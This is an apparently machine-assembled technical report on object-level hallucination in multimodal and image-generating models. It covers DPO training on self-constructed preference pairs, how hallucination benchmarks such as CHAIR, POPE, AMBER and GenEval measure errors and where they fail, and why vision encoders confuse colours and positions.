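# Object-level hallucination in multimodal models and training on self-constructed preference data

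## Object-level hallucination and preference pairs: the basics

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images, so it can answer questions about a photograph in text. A unified multimodal model can also generate images, usually from a written prompt. Both kinds produce outputs that read well or look good but are wrong about the objects. For example, a model might mention a dog that isn't in the photograph, or generate a blue cup when prompted for a green one. Researchers call these errors object-level hallucinations, and they were common in the models of 2023. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers to 146 image questions. The checkers found at least one hallucination in 61.0% of the answers from LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and in 45.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4V.

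One remedy is to train the model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse, so that it becomes more likely to produce the better kind. People or a stronger model can write or rank the pairs, or the model being trained can supply them itself. Using the model's own pairs is cheaper, and the examples resemble what it already produces, but the method depends on the model identifying which of its outputs are correct, even though it makes mistakes about objects. Most of the published experiments use models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, many of them old by 2026 standards.

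### From photograph to text

Many of these experiments use LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model has three parts.

The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. *Imp* (2024) gives the total as 576. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each of these vectors to the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, a 7- or 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, then receives the 576 image vectors and the user's request as one sequence. It generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

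At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image vectors, the request and the answer so far. Nothing in this design forces the next word to depend much on the image. The model also has a language prior, a tendency to favour words that usually come next in text regardless of the image, and this can conflict with what the image shows. For example, in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) added a certain amount of visual noise to a picture of a knife and a plate. "Fork" then became a more likely continuation of "there are a knife and" than "plate", although a person could still recognise the picture easily.

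Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two stages, keeping the vision encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of requests with answers. The 13-billion-parameter version takes about a day to train on eight A100 GPUs, and all of its data are public. This probably explains why researchers kept using it long after stronger models appeared.

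### From text to image

A unified model needs a way to output pictures. Janus-Pro (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating a picture as a kind of text. It comes in versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters and has two separate routes for images. To understand images, it uses an encoder called SigLIP and a connector, much as LLaVA-1.5 does. To generate them, it uses an image tokenizer built for *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

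The tokenizer uses a codebook of 16,384 learned vectors as a vocabulary of visual fragments. To encode a picture of 384 by 384 pixels, it shrinks each side by a factor of 16, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of vectors. It then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest codebook entry, so the picture becomes 576 whole numbers. (LLaVA-1.5 also produces 576 vectors per picture, but it divides the picture differently, and its vectors are continuous and don't come from a codebook.) To generate a picture, Janus-Pro reads the prompt and predicts the 576 numbers one at a time, row by row from the top left. A decoder then looks up the corresponding codebook vectors and converts them to pixels.

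The probability of a whole picture is therefore the product of 576 token probabilities, just as the probability of a sentence is the product of its word probabilities. A training method that needs only the probability of an output works on both pictures and sentences.

Some unified models also use diffusion, a technique that starts from noise and removes it gradually. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of these from purely token-based models such as Janus. In BAGEL, a single transformer handles text and images and predicts the image by diffusion. In OmniGen2, a vision-language model passes its internal states to a separate diffusion network. All these designs were still in use in October 2026, when *DiFuse* (2026) surveyed the field. Diffusion models do not usually provide a readily available product of token probabilities,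 so preference training on them needs further approximations.

### What counts as an object-level hallucination

An object-level hallucination is an output that is wrong about which objects are present, or about their attributes, number or relations. A description is judged against the photograph, and a generated image against the prompt. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination for both tasks as any inconsistency between the output and either the input or established world knowledge. Only conflicts with the input matter here. Mistaking the pyramid at the Louvre for one in Egypt, for example, is an error about the world, which the survey classes separately.

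| Type | Described image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The text mentions a fork; the table holds a knife and a plate | The prompt asks for a knife and a plate; the plate is missing |
| Attribute | "A red car"; the car is blue | The prompt asks for an oval clock; the clock is triangular |
| Number | "Two cars"; there is one | The prompt asks for three cups; there are four |
| Relation | "A cat on the table"; the cat is under it | The prompt puts a computer mouse to the right of a book; the mouse is above it |

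The clock and the computer mouse are the survey's examples, and the red car and the cat come from *GLSim* (2025).

The two columns differ in how they treat omissions. A description that leaves out the plate is less complete but not false, whereas an image that leaves out a plate its prompt asked for has failed to follow the prompt. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts missing and distorted objects in generated images as hallucinations, along with invented ones. Invented objects are harder to identify in generated images than in descriptions, because every image contains things its prompt didn't mention, and some of these, such as trees in a park, are not errors.

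Researchers also classify types of hallucination differently, which affects how to read their numbers. Chen and Min's survey reserves "object-level" for an object's type, count and location, and puts colour and relations on separate levels. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for the whole family but treats number and spatial position as attributes. The benchmark *AMBER*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), also treats number as an attribute. Its relation questions cover only whether two objects touch, so a model could confuse left and right without losing points on them. A mistaken identity, such as apples described as peaches, fits most naturally under existence because the text names something the image lacks, but *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* calls it an attribute error.

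Human annotators working for Yu and colleagues corrected about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin. Of their corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. These are shares of all corrections, not error rates, so the share for attributes such as colour may be low simply because Muffin mentions them less often than objects. In image generation, Janus-Pro-7B scores 0.90 for colours, 0.79 for positions and 0.59 for counting on the GenEval benchmark.

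### The preference pair and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input $x$, one marked as preferred ($y_w$, the winner) and the other as rejected ($y_l$, the loser). In image description, $x$ is a photograph with a request, and the outputs are texts. In image generation, $x$ is a prompt, and the outputs are images.

Training on such pairs requires a link between an either-or label and a quantity that an optimiser can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and sets the probability that the winner beats the loser to

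$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference counts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, fits a separate network to predict the reward from people's comparisons. It then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate network. The penalised problem has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

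$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the best model under the penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output. But it depends only on the input, so it is the same for winner and loser and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the model under training in the place of $\pi$ gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

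$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training assigns to output $y$ given input $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
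- $\rho(y)$, the logarithm of their ratio (the log-ratio), measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that output.
- $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference.
- $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue car, the preferred description is "a blue car by a fence", the rejected one is "a red car by a fence", and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected one to −3, the preferred description becomes about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the brackets is then $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$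 is about 0.62, the loss falls to about 0.47.

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. A large $\beta$ thus makes the loss small after the model has changed only a little, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

If the label were reversed, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.97, and further training would push the model towards the output with the red car. DPO doesn't check whether the preferred output is true, so any accuracy in the training must come from the verifier, which decides whether a statement about an image is true. The verifier can be a person, an object detector, another model or the model itself.

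The two sentences about the car differ in a single word, so the loss depends almost entirely on the colour. Real pairs usually differ in more ways. Yu and colleagues divide the differences between a preferred and a rejected answer into the behaviour one wants to teach, superficial patterns that happen to go with it (such as a favourite phrase), and random variation in wording. DPO trains the model on all three. If the preferred answers come from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from LLaVA, the model may learn little about cars and mostly pick up GPT-4's style.

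### Four ingredients, each the model's own or external

Preference data consists of an input, a preferred output, a rejected output, and a label marking which output is preferred. Each of these can come from the model being trained or from an outside source.

The first methods used feedback from people and from OpenAI's models. LLaVA-RLHF (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*) came first, followed by HA-DPO (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Hallucinations*), RLHF-V and, in early 2024, POVID (Zhou and colleagues). Later methods, including OSPO and AVES-DPO (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning with Your Own Voice*), use neither human annotators nor proprietary models.

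| Method | Input | Preferred output | Rejected output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | Existing images and questions | Model's own | Model's own | Crowdworkers |
| HA-DPO, Zhao and colleagues | Existing photographs | Model's own, corrected and reworded by GPT-4 | Model's own, reworded by GPT-4 | GPT-4, using human annotations |
| RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues | Existing images; existing and GPT-4 prompts | Model's own, corrected by people | Model's own | People |
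| POVID, Zhou and colleagues | Existing images and questions | Answer from an existing dataset | Same answer with errors added by GPT-4V; model's own output for a noised image | Follows from the construction |
| AVES-DPO, Lim and colleagues | Existing photographs | Model's own, corrected by itself | Model's own | Object detectors and other multimodal models |
| OSPO, Oh and colleagues | Model's own prompts | Model's own image | Model's own image | Construction, then the model's own yes/no answers |

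In the strict sense, preference data is self-constructed when the outputs and the labels both come from the model being trained. By that standard LLaVA-RLHF is halfway there. Both answers in each pair are on-policy, which means that the researchers sampled them from the model itself, but people chose between them, at a cost of about 3,000 dollars for 10,000 comparisons. (Sun and colleagues used these to train a separate reward network, not DPO.)

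POVID, by contrast, does not need anyone to compare its answers, since an answer with deliberate errors should be worse than the original. But its preferred answers are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not write them. They come from a dataset that GPT-4 generated from captions and object locations, without access to the images. Sun and colleagues point out that some of the dataset's answers do not match the images, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the answers' accuracy when they call them ground truth.

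AVES-DPO shows how loosely authors use the word "self". Lim and colleagues list its source of feedback as "Self" in their comparison with other methods, and LLaVA-1.5 does write both the faulty description and the corrected one. But external models determine which statements are false. These are the object detectors YOLO and Grounding DINO and two Qwen3-VL models with about 30 billion parameters each.

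OSPO, which Oh and colleagues tested on Janus-Pro-1B and 7B, comes closest to the strict sense. Janus-Pro writes a prompt and an altered version of it, draws an image for each, and answers yes/no questions about both images so that the researchers can discard unreliable pairs. This is easier for image generation than for image description, because the model can write its own prompts, whereas all the description methods above take their pictures from an existing collection. OSPO still uses some outside input, since the researchers wrote the templates and chose the categories from which the model produces its prompts.

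## Measuring how often a model gets objects wrong

Before training a model to make fewer object errors, researchers need a baseline measurement of how often it makes them and of which types. They generate outputs for images that will stay out of the training data, using a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, then score and save the outputs. After training, they repeat the run with only the model changed. A baseline copied from another paper is a poor substitute because the wording of the prompt alone can double a hallucination score.

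### Counting invented objects

The usual measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has an object-level and a caption-level version:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

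$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions that mention at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators labelled objects of 80 classes. A script splits each caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to match them to the classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It does not count "hot dog" as a dog. It then compares the matched objects with those that annotators outlined in the image or mentioned in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because using only one would count more correct mentions as hallucinations. People leave objects out of captions, and the outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables.

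Suppose a photograph shows a black cat on a couch with a book, a remote control and a potted plant, and the model writes "a cat on a couch next to a chair and a table". The caption names four objects, but the chair and the table are not in the photograph. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and the caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIR<sub>s</sub>.

The caption "a green cat under a couch" scores a perfect 0 if both objects are present, even if the colour and position are wrong. An invented lamp would not count as an error either, because COCO has no class for lamps. The caption "a cat" also scores 0, since Rohrbach and colleagues deliberately ignored omissions on the grounds that a caption is a summary and need not list everything. If the score is used for training, however, a model can easily improve it by describing less.

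Coverage guards against this. It is the share of the objects really present that the description mentions:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{annotated objects that the description mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects in the image}}$$

The caption with the chair and the table covers two of the five objects, or 40%, and "a cat" covers 20%. *AMBER*, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes coverage as a standard score. For COCO images, the same quantity is usually called recall, as in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025).

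Coverage can drop sharply when a method reduces hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a method called REVERSE on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.0% to 10.2%, but coverage also fell, from 51.7% to 26.9%. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show that the model mentioned about half as many of the objects.

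### Why the same model gets different CHAIR scores

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two requests that mean nearly the same: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second, the original LLaVA wrote longer captions, and its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose from 32.7% to 62.7% and its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 10.5% to 18.8%. The models' ranking also changed, with LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's on the first request and slightly higher on the second.

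Length explains much of this, because each additional object a model mentions is another chance for error. Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points and found that coverage and hallucination tended to rise together. Length affects the caption-level score most, because a single error is enough to count the whole description as hallucinated. In their tests, GPT-4V had a lower object-level rate than Qwen-VL, a smaller open model (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its descriptions contained an error (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered 67.1% of the objects, while Qwen-VL covered 49.4%.

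The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. Compagnoni and colleagues report object-level hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, without further training, of 7.6% on AMBER, 13.9% on a set of COCO images and 25.6% on Object HalBench. The three tests use different images, requests and methods of finding objects in the text.

Object HalBench also uses COCO labels. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) describes a version with 300 image-request pairs and eight wordings for the requests. Yu and colleagues had introduced the eight wordings to make the scores more stable. The benchmark uses a GPT model instead of a word list to extract the objects from the description, which should help with unusual phrasing but makes the score depend on the version of that model.

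Protocols vary even among results reported as "Object HalBench". Lim and colleagues used 500 COCO images, a single request and exact word matching, so their figures are closer to ordinary CHAIR. The denominator can also vary. If a model mentions a COCO object in 240 of 300 descriptions and hallucinates in 60, its rate is 20% of all descriptions but 25% of those that mention any object. Using all descriptions as the denominator gives a lower rate to a model that avoids naming objects.

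To test descriptions, AMBER gives a model 1,004 images, each with the prompt "Describe this image." Annotators labelled 337 kinds of object, including backgrounds such as floors and sky, so its coverage score is more meaningful than one based on 80 classes. AMBER's scoring script extracts the nouns from each description and keeps those on its object list. It computes CHAIR for each description and averages the results, so a wrong object counts more in a short description than in a long one. It also reports Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as likely hallucinations for that image.

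Wang and colleagues note that the script can mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object. AMBER checks only nouns, so, like the original CHAIR, it cannot detect a wrong colour or position in a description.

Zhao and colleagues tried to close this gap with the sentence-level hallucination ratio, the share of sentences that contain any error. GPT-4 checks descriptions of 200 images against detailed human annotations and flags wrong attributes and actions as well as invented objects. Zhao and colleagues put GPT-4's accuracy at about 95%. The ratio better matches what most people mean by a correct description, but it costs more to compute, and the result depends on the judge model and on how complete the annotations are.

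### Asking yes/no questions

Yes/no questions avoid the problem of extracting objects from text. POPE, also by Li and colleagues, consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The common version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

- The random version draws them from all the absent classes.
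- The popular version uses the classes most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version uses the classes that most often appear together with the objects in the image, such as a fork when there is a knife.

POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 can hide a strong bias toward answering "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Some early models scored little higher. On the random version, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95.4% of the questions and reached an F1 of 68.7%, although its accuracy was 54.4%. The share of "yes" answers should therefore appear next to any POPE score.

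AMBER has a larger set of yes/no questions, with 4,924 about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. The attribute questions cover state (such as colour and shape), number and action, and the relation questions cover only contact. All the existence questions are about absent objects, so a model could get a perfect existence score by always answering "no".

The most useful AMBER figure for a baseline is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 71.5% of the suggestions about absent objects, 60.2% of those about contact and only 43.8% of those about states such as colour and shape. GPT-4V rejected 89.6%, 90.3% and 88.9% respectively. LLaVA-1.5 therefore accepted more than half of the false suggestions about an object's state, a weakness that CHAIR would not have revealed.

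MME tests position directly. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote two questions for every image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model's score on each subtask is the percentage of questions it answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it gets both questions right, for a maximum of 200. Random guessing gives 50 plus 25, or 75, and always answering "yes" gives 50. In the 2023 results, the best score was 185 for colour but 153 for position, and GPT-4V scored 95 for position. But each of these two subtasks has only 30 images, so one wrong answer can lower a score by five points.

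Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradicted its own detailed description of the image, so success at yes/no questions doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. They therefore built MMHal-Bench from open questions, with 12 in each of eight categories: attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, environment, whole-image descriptions and a mixed group. GPT-4 rates each answer using the names of objects in the image and an answer written by a person, without seeing the image itself.

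Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases when judging two models. But Yu and colleagues judged the object lists too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people check the answers. Short or evasive answers can also score well on the benchmark. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) raised the scores from three newer judges merely by adding hedges and stock phrases. Sun and colleagues also selected questions that the original LLaVA got wrong, so the scores don't estimate error rates in ordinary use.

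With only 96 questions, chance also affects the score. If a model hallucinates on half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Each category has only 12 questions, so the separate scores for attributes and spatial relations are very weak evidence.

| Benchmark | The model's task | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR on COCO | Describe an image | No | No |
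| Object HalBench | Describe an image | No | No |
| AMBER, descriptions | Describe an image | No | No |
| POPE | Answer yes/no questions | No | No |
| AMBER, questions | Answer yes/no questions | State, number, action | Contact only |
| MME, object subtasks | Answer paired yes/no questions | Colour, number | Position |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer open questions | Yes, few questions | Spatial, few questions |

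### Errors in the answer key

Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 POPE images for *RePOPE*. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter counted as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the original annotators had missed a person in the background.

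Because of these labelling errors, a model loses points for correctly denying that the scooter is a motorcycle. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 open models by average F1, while the more cautious InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Most of the original F1 scores were within a few points of each other, so differences of a point or two between models on the old labels mean very little.

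As models improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the image and examines the others more closely. The system gave 234 quick answers that were wrong by the original POPE labels. By the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were wrong.

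Many models learned from COCO photographs or from instructions based on them. Because of this contamination, tests on COCO may overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues therefore took AMBER's images from a part of COCO without public annotations and from the photo site Unsplash. Fu and colleagues wrote all of MME's questions by hand, and Sun and colleagues used images from another collection's validation and test sets. These precautions date from 2023, and all three benchmarks have since been public for about three years, so newer training sets may now include their questions.

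### Scoring generated images

For generated images, a scoring model must check each picture against its prompt. Oh and colleagues tested OSPO on the three most common benchmarks.

GenEval has about 550 short prompts in six categories: single object, two objects, counting, colours, position and colour attribution (giving each of two objects its own colour). A detector called Mask2Former finds the objects in the picture. Simple rules then check how many there are and compare the locations of their outlines, while CLIP classifies their colours. The overall score averages the six categories, so it can hide large differences between them. *DraCo* (2025) lists an overall score of 0.55 for SDXL, an image generator from 2023, with 0.98 for single objects and 0.15 for position.

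T2I-CompBench++ has 2,400 test prompts and is the only one of the three with separate scores for shape and texture. It scores colours, shapes and textures using answers to questions about the image from BLIP, an older vision-language model. A detector called UniDet checks counts and positions, with a depth estimator for relations such as "in front of". For actions and other non-spatial relations, the usual score is CLIP's measure of how well image and text match. This measure is imprecise, because two sentences with the same words in a different order can get similar scores.

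DPG-Bench has 1,065 long prompts, averaging 84 tokens each. It breaks each prompt into small questions, which the model mPLUG answers from the generated image. The score is the share of requirements that the image meets, so one wrong colour among twenty requirements lowers it by only 5 percentage points. DPG-Bench is therefore better for testing whether a model follows a long prompt as a whole than for finding a specific weakness.

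All these scorers make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more as the images improve. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its own images that GenEval's scorer had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%), including images in the counting and position categories. This suggests that for a strong generator, most of the remaining "errors" on GenEval may be the scorer's. The check doesn't fully estimate GenEval's accuracy, since GPT-5.5 can also be wrong and nobody re-examined the images that had passed. *EPIC* treats the benchmark as largely saturated and relies on GenEval 2, a 2025 successor designed to address this problem.

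Scores are also noisy because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the standard error of its benchmark score was about 1.3 points for the generator SD3.5-M and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein, so an apparent gain of two points could easily be luck. Averaging over four images per prompt cut the standard errors to about 0.6 and 1.2.

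### Where current models stand

POPE can still identify weak models, but it hardly distinguishes between strong ones, because good open models already made few errors about the existence of common objects in 2025. Ovis2-4B reached an average F1 of 94.2% with the corrected POPE labels, and InternVL2.5-78B reached 94.1%. In *SpecLook* (November 2026), 98.0% of the quick answers were correct by these labels, but these were only the answers that the system had classified as safe to give after one look.

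How well current models handle attributes and relations is much less clear. The AMBER and MME scores by category date from 2023, and GPT-4V's 95 out of 200 for position doesn't show how its successors perform. This report has no comparable 2026 figures for the leading models on colour, shape or left and right in photographs. Low error rates on existence don't imply low error rates on attributes, since LLaVA-1.5 was much worse at rejecting false descriptions of an object's state than at rejecting absent objects. Anyone who needs to know how a current model performs on attributes can test it with AMBER's attribute questions.

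The original GenEval is now too easy for the best image generators, and a model can score high on it and still fail often on difficult prompts. Harder tests include GenEval 2; GenEval++, which uses more complex combinations and stricter scoring; and *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for frontier image models. Janus-Pro-7B scores 0.59 for counting on the original GenEval, so that benchmark can still measure improvements to the model.

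### What to measure before training

For a model that describes images, four measures are enough to start with:

- **AMBER descriptions:** report CHAIR, the share of descriptions with a hallucination, coverage and average length together.
- **AMBER yes/no questions:** report state, number and contact separately, with the share of false suggestions rejected and the share of true ones accepted.
- **Position questions:** write a few hundred about left, right, above and below, in yes/no pairs like MME's. MME's own set is too small to detect modest changes.
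- **A check by hand:** have a person mark every wrong object, attribute, number and relation in about 100 descriptions. Automatic description scores miss most of these types.

POPE is worth adding for comparison with earlier work, preferably in the adversarial version with the corrected labels.

For a model that generates images, a good evaluation combines GenEval scores by category, using four images per prompt, with the shape, texture and spatial parts of T2I-CompBench++. If the model already scores above about 0.9 on GenEval, GenEval 2 should replace it. Looking at a sample of both failed and passed images then shows how often the scorer is wrong. If a detector or judge will also label the training pairs, at least one measure should use a different detector or judge, because the model may learn to satisfy that particular scorer.

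## Why models get colours, shapes and positions wrong

A benchmark score shows how often a model gets a colour or a position wrong, but not where in the model the error arises. Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". The vision encoder may have failed to record the colour. Or it may have recorded the colour correctly, but the language model attached it to another object, ignored it, or gave the answer that is more common in text. The output is the same in each case, but preference training can fix only some of these errors.

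### What the vision encoder fails to separate

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, learned by comparing one summary vector per image with one per caption. Most captions differ in what they mention, so a network can usually match an image to its caption without registering how things are arranged. Researchers therefore suspected that CLIP treats an image as a "bag of words". *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) gives the example that CLIP might register a mug and a plate but not that the mug is on the left.

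*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for such blind spots by searching two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", images that look different but get nearly the same CLIP vector. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in the reference encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without text. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and called the benchmark MMVP. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models to beat 25%, and LLaVA-1.5 fell below it.

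The researchers then sorted the questions into nine visual patterns and tested encoders directly. Larger encoders with more training data did better on only two patterns, colour and state. LLaVA-1.5's encoder, a CLIP model, matched 20.0% of the colour pairs and 6.7% of the position pairs. A 384-pixel version of SigLIP, the encoder family Janus-Pro uses, matched 66.7% and 13.3%. But each pattern had only 15 pairs, so 6.7% is a single pair. A lower-resolution version of the same CLIP model matched 53.3% of the colour pairs, so even the large gap for colour may be partly noise.

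LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. *Eyes Wide Shut?* took this as a sign that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the whole model. However, the correlation was calculated from nine data points, and the researchers had chosen the images because CLIP failed on them.

Li, Koh and Du showed that the encoder keeps more information than these results suggest. They used What'sUp, a set of photographs that vary little except in whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, on or under another. CLIP matched both captions correctly for only 1.9% of the left/right pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to favour the same caption for both images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same frozen encoder, got 93.2%, so the encoder's output must have contained the information about left and right.

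CLIP matches captions using only the summary vector, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives the 576 patch vectors. Li, Koh and Du trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone and another, in the same way, on the patch vectors. The first answered 8.7% of the left/right pairs correctly, and the second 68.9%. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's data did not help, even with left/right-swapped captions added as wrong answers.

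LLaVA-1.5 still isn't good at positions, getting only 52.4% of the on/under pairs and 52.9% of the front/behind pairs right. The test is also easier than writing a description, since the model only has to give "yes" a higher probability for the right caption than for the wrong one. With the same scoring method, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% on the MMVP images and CLIP got 14.0%.

The vision encoder still matters. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that mixing DINOv2 features into LLaVA improved its answers on the MMVP benchmark until those features made up about three quarters of the mixture, but the model became worse at following instructions as their share rose.

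### Tying each colour to the right object

A model can detect every colour and shape in a scene and still combine them wrongly. The list "red, blue, square, circle" fits both a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle. Psychologists call keeping each object's features together "binding". People also make binding errors when they have to respond very quickly. For example, they may report a red square after glimpsing a green square and a red circle.

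Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests from this branch of psychology. In one, the models had to say whether an image contained a target object. They were always right when looking for a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects in the image. They did worse when looking for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which share either its shape or its colour. Accuracy on this task was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors.

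In another test, the models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

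Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors arise because models reuse one internal code for "green" and one for "triangle" across objects, which lets features get attached to the wrong object. A model with a separate code for every combination of colour and shape would not confuse a green triangle with a yellow one, but it couldn't handle combinations it had never seen. The argument fits the results, though the experiments used simple shapes in crowded scenes, which are much more demanding than a photograph with two cars. LLaVA-1.5 did so badly on the search and counting tests that the researchers reported it separately, so their results provide little evidence about binding in that model.

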